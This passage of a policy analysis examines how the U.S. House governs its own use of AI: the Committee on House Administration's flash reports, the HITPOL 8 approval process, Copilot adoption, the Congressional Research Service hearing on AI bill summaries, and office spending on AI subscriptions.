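- The SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act (H.R. 8881) passed the House on 23 June 2026. It would make the Small Business Administration report each year on its AI use, including how it can keep humans involved in decisions that AI informs. It covers only that agency.

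Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes AI scholarships and fellowships, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

The only AI law on Steptoe's list was the Take It Down Act, which does not address how agencies use AI. Two other laws overlap with the chapter. The Chance to Compete Act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, wrote skills-based hiring into federal law for government jobs in general. It can't be attributed to the Task Force, because Congress had already been working on the bill for nearly two years. The defense authorization law of December 2025 directed the Defense Department to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems but did not cover civilian agencies.

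Congress has also sent agencies narrower instructions through spending bills. Akin Gump's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* describes one asking the FCC to brief Congress on illegal AI-generated robocalls. It appears in an explanatory statement, which guides agencies but ordinarily lacks the force of law.

### Praise and criticism

The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, called the task force's recommendations "forward-thinking". Most of the recommendations it highlighted in *Bipartisan House Task Force Releases AI Report* came from this chapter. The council's members sell technology and services to agencies, so they stand to benefit from advice to adopt more AI.

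Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the report as a whole. She welcomed its account of harms from algorithmic decisions, such as discrimination, but said it made few meaningful recommendations to address them and heavily favored adopting AI. Her criticism fits most of this chapter. For example, an agency could "support flexible governance" without changing anything. Her criticism is less fair to the notice recommendation, which is specific and would help people challenge bad decisions.

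Obernolte had already defended the Task Force's caution at the launch. He called it "foolish" to think that Congress understood AI well enough to settle its regulation with a single large law, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). One expert quoted by Iyer and Hendrix also praised the incremental approach as suited to a technology that changes quickly. These are reasonable arguments against a single law for the whole AI industry, but weak arguments for delay on federal agencies, because Congress already sets the agencies' procedures and Comer and Raskin's bill was the sort of limited step an incremental approach calls for.

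### What the Committee could copy

The Committee on House Administration is not in the table because Rule X gives it no general authority over the civil service, procurement, NIST or administrative procedure. The rule assigns the National Archives and public records to the Oversight Committee, although House Administration's one item on executive papers sounds relevant to AI records.

The Committee on House Administration has a role at two election agencies, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Chapter 35 of title 44 of the U.S. Code excludes the FEC from its definition of an agency, and OMB's AI memos use that definition, so they do not cover the FEC. If Congress wanted rules for how the FEC uses AI, for example to sort complaints, it would need to write them separately, and that work would naturally start in the Committee.

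The Committee has more scope to influence the legislative branch agencies, which OMB's memos do not bind. It could press the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office to follow NIST's framework, publish lists of their AI systems and define the AI skills their staff need. Much of this would not need a statute, since the Committee already oversees their operations.

Public notice is less relevant to agencies that mainly serve Congress, but the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, rules on applications from the public. If AI helped an examiner refuse to register a song, the songwriter could get the same kind of notice as the disability applicant. The office already lets applicants request reconsideration twice, so it would mainly need to add the disclosure and ensure that a person reviewed the original application. The Judiciary Committee has jurisdiction over copyright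 law and would probably want a say in any bill, but the Library could adopt the practice without legislation.

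## AI inside Congress

The Task Force wrote very little about how Congress should use AI. Under one of the report's guiding principles, Congress and other public bodies should use AI to improve their services, but no recommendation in the report's overview covers Congress's own operations. The Committee had already been working on the subject for more than a year when the report came out.

### Licenses, lists and guardrails

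In June 2023 the House approved one AI tool, ChatGPT Plus, for research and evaluation only. The House gave 200 staff members licenses in exchange for information about how they used the tool, and collected more than 200 uses, according to the final flash report from the Committee on House Administration.

That summer the Committee looked for public information on how legislative branch bodies used AI and found almost none. It asked four of them for monthly updates: the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Clerk, and the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), who runs the House's technology and support services. The Committee wanted each to list its AI uses and write internal rules based on NIST's AI risk framework. Under that framework, an organization decides who is responsible for AI ("govern"), works out where it is used and what could go wrong ("map"), tests for those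 problems ("measure"), and acts on the results ("manage").

The Committee on House Administration summarized the replies in its flash reports, beginning with *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* in September 2023. The reports came out monthly until December 2023 and quarterly in 2024. In November 2023 the Committee told the CAO to review the AI features of already approved vendors before exploring new pilot projects, and urged the office to publish a list of its AI uses. The CAO kept the full list internal, so in December the Committee published a selection. It included help desk chatbots, scheduling, letters to constituents, first drafts of talking points, and the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law.

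At a hearing on 30 January 2024, officials from the Chief Administrative Officer's office, the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the Government Accountability Office described early projects, such as making old copyright records easier to search. On 19 March the Committee held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might give to AI. House officers and outside experts, including Elham Tabassi of NIST, took part, and about 150 chiefs of staff attended, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

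The Committee drew on the roundtable to write five "guardrails" for House offices. These are human responsibility for significant decisions, clear policies, testing before and after a tool is adopted, openness about AI's role, and training. In a footnote, the Committee disclosed that it had used an AI tool while editing the guardrails.

### How the House AI policy works

The Committee on House Administration asked the CAO for an AI policy in August 2023 and received a formal draft in late June 2024. The policy, House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8), took effect on 28 August, according to ExecutiveGov. The Committee announced it on 19 September in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). Only an overview was published, because the full text contains sensitive cybersecurity recommendations, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy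 for AI use*.

The flash reports and the press coverage describe the approval process for a new use:

1. A staff member proposes the use on an internal request form.
2. The CAO's office logs the request and carries out a cybersecurity review.
3. Senior staff at the CAO's AI center discuss the request, and the CAO sends the Committee a recommendation.
4. The Committee decides whether to approve the tool for that use. House staff can check a list of vetted uses and their current status.

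The House approves AI tools for defined purposes, so a staff member can break the rules even with an approved chatbot. Suppose a woman whose disability claim was denied asks her representative for help. A caseworker could ask the chatbot to explain the appeals process but could not paste in her medical letter, because House guidance forbids entering sensitive constituent information.

The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. The House fast-tracked some uses, such as AI that supplements assistive technology for people with disabilities. It prohibited others, such as generating deepfake images of people and using them without permission.

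In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat with a neurological disease that had weakened her speech, announced that she was using an AI model of her earlier voice. A stranger could use much the same software to fake statements in her voice. Wexton's model came before the policy, so it did not test the approval process, but it shows why banning all synthetic voices would have been a mistake and why consent and purpose are better grounds for a rule.

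A product rated high risk can still be approved. Of the cloud and AI products approved in the first half of 2026, the House's cybersecurity staff rated 90 percent as moderate risk and 1 percent as high risk, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

### Why the Committee turned to purchasing

The Committee first treated AI mainly as something staff would seek out, such as a chatbot on a website. It changed its approach after examining the House's software vendors in 2023 and finding that they were rushing to add AI to products the House had already approved. A caseworker could open the constituent mail program she had used for years and find a button that drafted replies. She would not need to request a new tool, and she might not think of a rule about chatbots.

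The Committee could identify these features during purchasing, because offices already needed approval for much of their software. Between April and June 2024, it added the guardrails to the technology approval forms and began applying them to funding requests. It also set out to contact every approved vendor of casework and transcription software to explain the House's expectations and ask about planned AI features.

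This check is sensible but has gaps. A vendor can add a feature during a contract, and free chatbots and personal accounts may never go through purchasing. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he had put years of his contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters.

Stricter review could also push more staff to use personal accounts if official approval takes too long. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) recommended full review for higher-risk tools, a simpler process for the rest, and public guidelines for vendors. Wilson, a former deputy staff director of the Committee, now works at the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI.

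### Comparison with the report

The House program and the report's chapter on federal agencies are most alike on standards. The Task Force advised agencies to use NIST's guidelines, and the Committee had been telling the legislative branch to follow NIST's framework since 2023. Both also favored rules that can change with the technology. The House acted on that preference by requiring a full review of HITPOL 8 at least once a year.

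The Task Force and the Committee differ more on transparency. The Task Force wanted agencies to tell people when AI played a role in government functions. The Committee relied mostly on lists of uses, and the lists from the CAO, the Architect of the Capitol and the Capitol Police were for internal use only. A constituent might learn from a public list that House offices use AI to draft letters, but not whether AI drafted the one she received. For AI's role in drafting legislation, the guardrails recommend only that the House consider disclosure. A weaker duty to disclose is easier to defend for a routine letter than for a decision on benefits, but the case for disclosure is stronger when AI has helped write a law.

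Both groups wanted people to remain responsible for important decisions. Current House guidance bars staff from using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. But human approval is worth little if nobody reads the output, as with the agency examiner who nearly always accepts an AI recommendation. In June 2026, someone in the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted a summary of a defense bill amendment, evidently without reading it carefully, because it included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna pointed out that nothing illegal had happened, and the Post found no breach of House rules.

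The House policy took effect almost four months before the Task Force report, so the report cannot have caused it. The similarities more likely come from shared sources, especially NIST. The policy could have influenced the report, because the Committee noted in its flash report for early 2024 that it had "representation" on the Task Force, presumably through Laurel Lee. There is no direct evidence that she or anyone else brought the policy into the Task Force's discussions.

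No public Committee document appears to cite the Task Force's report, not even the final flash report. Later documents attribute the House's AI work to the Committee instead. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* quotes language in the rules for the 119th Congress calling for guardrails and principles "from HITPOL 8". In June 2026, Committee chair Bryan Steil credited staff-built AI tools to processes the Committee had set up over the previous three years, according to the Committee's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

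### AI in House offices since 2024

The Committee does not appear to have published another flash report after December 2024, so the public lost its most regular account of AI in the House. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the annual reviews of HITPOL 8 have changed, because the policy's text is not public.

The House's treatment of Microsoft Copilot shows how much its practice has changed. In March 2024 the CAO barred staff from using the commercial version because it might leak House data to unapproved cloud services, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson announced in September 2025 that the House would adopt Copilot. The new version had stronger legal and data protections. PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members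 and Staffers* described a rollout of up to 6,000 one-year licenses by November, but according to The Washington Post, offices could not sign up until January 2026. By August about half the licenses were in use.

The House also allows ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. The CAO's House AI Center, which started in 2024 without dedicated staff or funding, released a secure chatbot to all House staff in June 2026. In the first half of 2026, the center also supported recommendations for 15 AI services and developed training for different jobs. AI software has captioned floor proceedings in English and Spanish since January 2026, and 18 member offices are testing a tool that uses AI to help sort constituents' problems by subject.

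Some offices want their own AI tools. At a December 2025 subcommittee hearing, a witness described a chatbot loaded with one member's position statements and draft bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Subcommittee Hearing on Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025). Restricting a chatbot to those documents makes it less likely to generate a position the member has not taken. In July 2026, the Committee's modernization subcommittee and the AI Center opened a program that lets staff build applications in a secure test environment with help from technical experts, according to the Committee's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026).

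The Senate has been more restrictive than the House. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate on AI safety. The Senate has not approved Claude. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* describes confusion among staff about which tools each chamber allows and what they can do with them.

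Access to approved tools has grown faster than knowledge of the rules. Most staff members who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules. Violations can in theory lead to suspension, dismissal or criminal penalties, but nobody the newspaper asked could name a case of formal discipline. Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. An office is supposed to have its own AI policy before it receives Copilot, and the AI Center offers to review these policies. But a former senior Republican aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all".

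### The Congressional Research Service hearing

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, provides members of both parties with confidential, nonpartisan research. It also summarizes bills and has a backlog of summaries to write. In 2024 the Committee repeatedly pressed CRS to use AI to write them faster.

On 25 June 2026 the full Committee held a hearing on the results, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). The only witness, CRS director Karen Donfried, testified that CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

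The figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because AI improved greatly over the two years of testing and a single total does not show how the newest model performed. CRS also applied a high standard, whether a draft was ready to publish. A draft that an analyst could fix in five minutes may fail that test but might still save time. Donfried said CRS and the Library planned to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot in fiscal 2027.

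Steil wanted CRS to move faster. He pointed to a tool that the staff of Keith Self, a Texas Republican, had built to summarize bills, suggest floor strategies and draft regulatory impact statements for less than a dollar per analysis. Steil gave no accuracy figures, so the example is weak evidence that CRS could do the same. Self's staff can decide how much error to accept in their own work, but CRS must produce summaries that both parties trust.

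Stephanie Bice, chair of the modernization subcommittee, asked whether CRS should build a custom model for bill summaries. Donfried proposed starting with smaller steps in the process. AI could first identify bills heading to the floor, for example, so that analysts knew which to summarize, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. CRS might train a model on legislative data later, if the Library received money for an AI platform.

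When Lee asked how AI could help offices answer constituents quickly, Donfried advised them to go to CRS first, because she was not confident that AI could produce accurate analysis. This advice favors her own agency, but her test results support it. Members were also divided. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, took the failure rate as a warning against trusting AI too much. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, worried about partisan answers. Joseph Morelle, the Committee's senior Democrat, supported AI that makes analysts more efficient but said it should never replace them.

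In a letter before the hearing, AGI (2026), an outside group, urged the Committee to press CRS for more timely analysis, usable data and greater transparency, while still protecting confidential work. A better model would help with only some of these goals.

Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year to fund specialized, confidential models and five data scientists and AI developers. In March the acting Librarian of Congress had requested $5.4 million for an AI platform to serve CRS and the Library's collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The Committee can oversee the work and argue for the money, but House funding bills start in the Appropriations Committee.

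### Spending on AI tools

Many House offices buy their own AI subscriptions. The House Chief Administrative Officer stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus in February 2024, partly in the hope that more people would use it if they no longer had to report back. Offices that wanted to keep it had to pay for it themselves, and their purchases appear in the *Statement of Disbursements*, the House's quarterly public spending record.

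POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched the records for AI products and found about $157,000 in spending from January 2025 to March 2026. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was about $71,000, 3.5 times as much as in the same quarter a year earlier. Members' offices did about two-thirds of the spending. ChatGPT accounted for 72 percent of the total, followed by the transcription service Otter.ai and Claude.

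Quartz (2026) reported that CNBC had counted at least $113,740 in congressional spending on AI in the year to March 2026, 88 percent of it for ChatGPT. Stan (2026) concluded in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* that Congress had picked a supplier before writing any rules for AI. That conclusion goes too far, because the 88 percent figure compares only two products. Claude accounts for the other 12 percent, and CNBC's total leaves out free accounts and AI features in larger software contracts.

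The biggest omission from the records is probably Copilot. The House bought thousands of licenses centrally, but POPVOX found no entry that names the product. The CAO's office paid Microsoft about $2.2 million over the period, but the descriptions are too general to show how much, if any, went to Copilot. The chatbot released to all staff in June 2026 could make the records even less useful as a measure of AI use. If offices cancel their own subscriptions and switch to it, visible spending may fall while use keeps growing.
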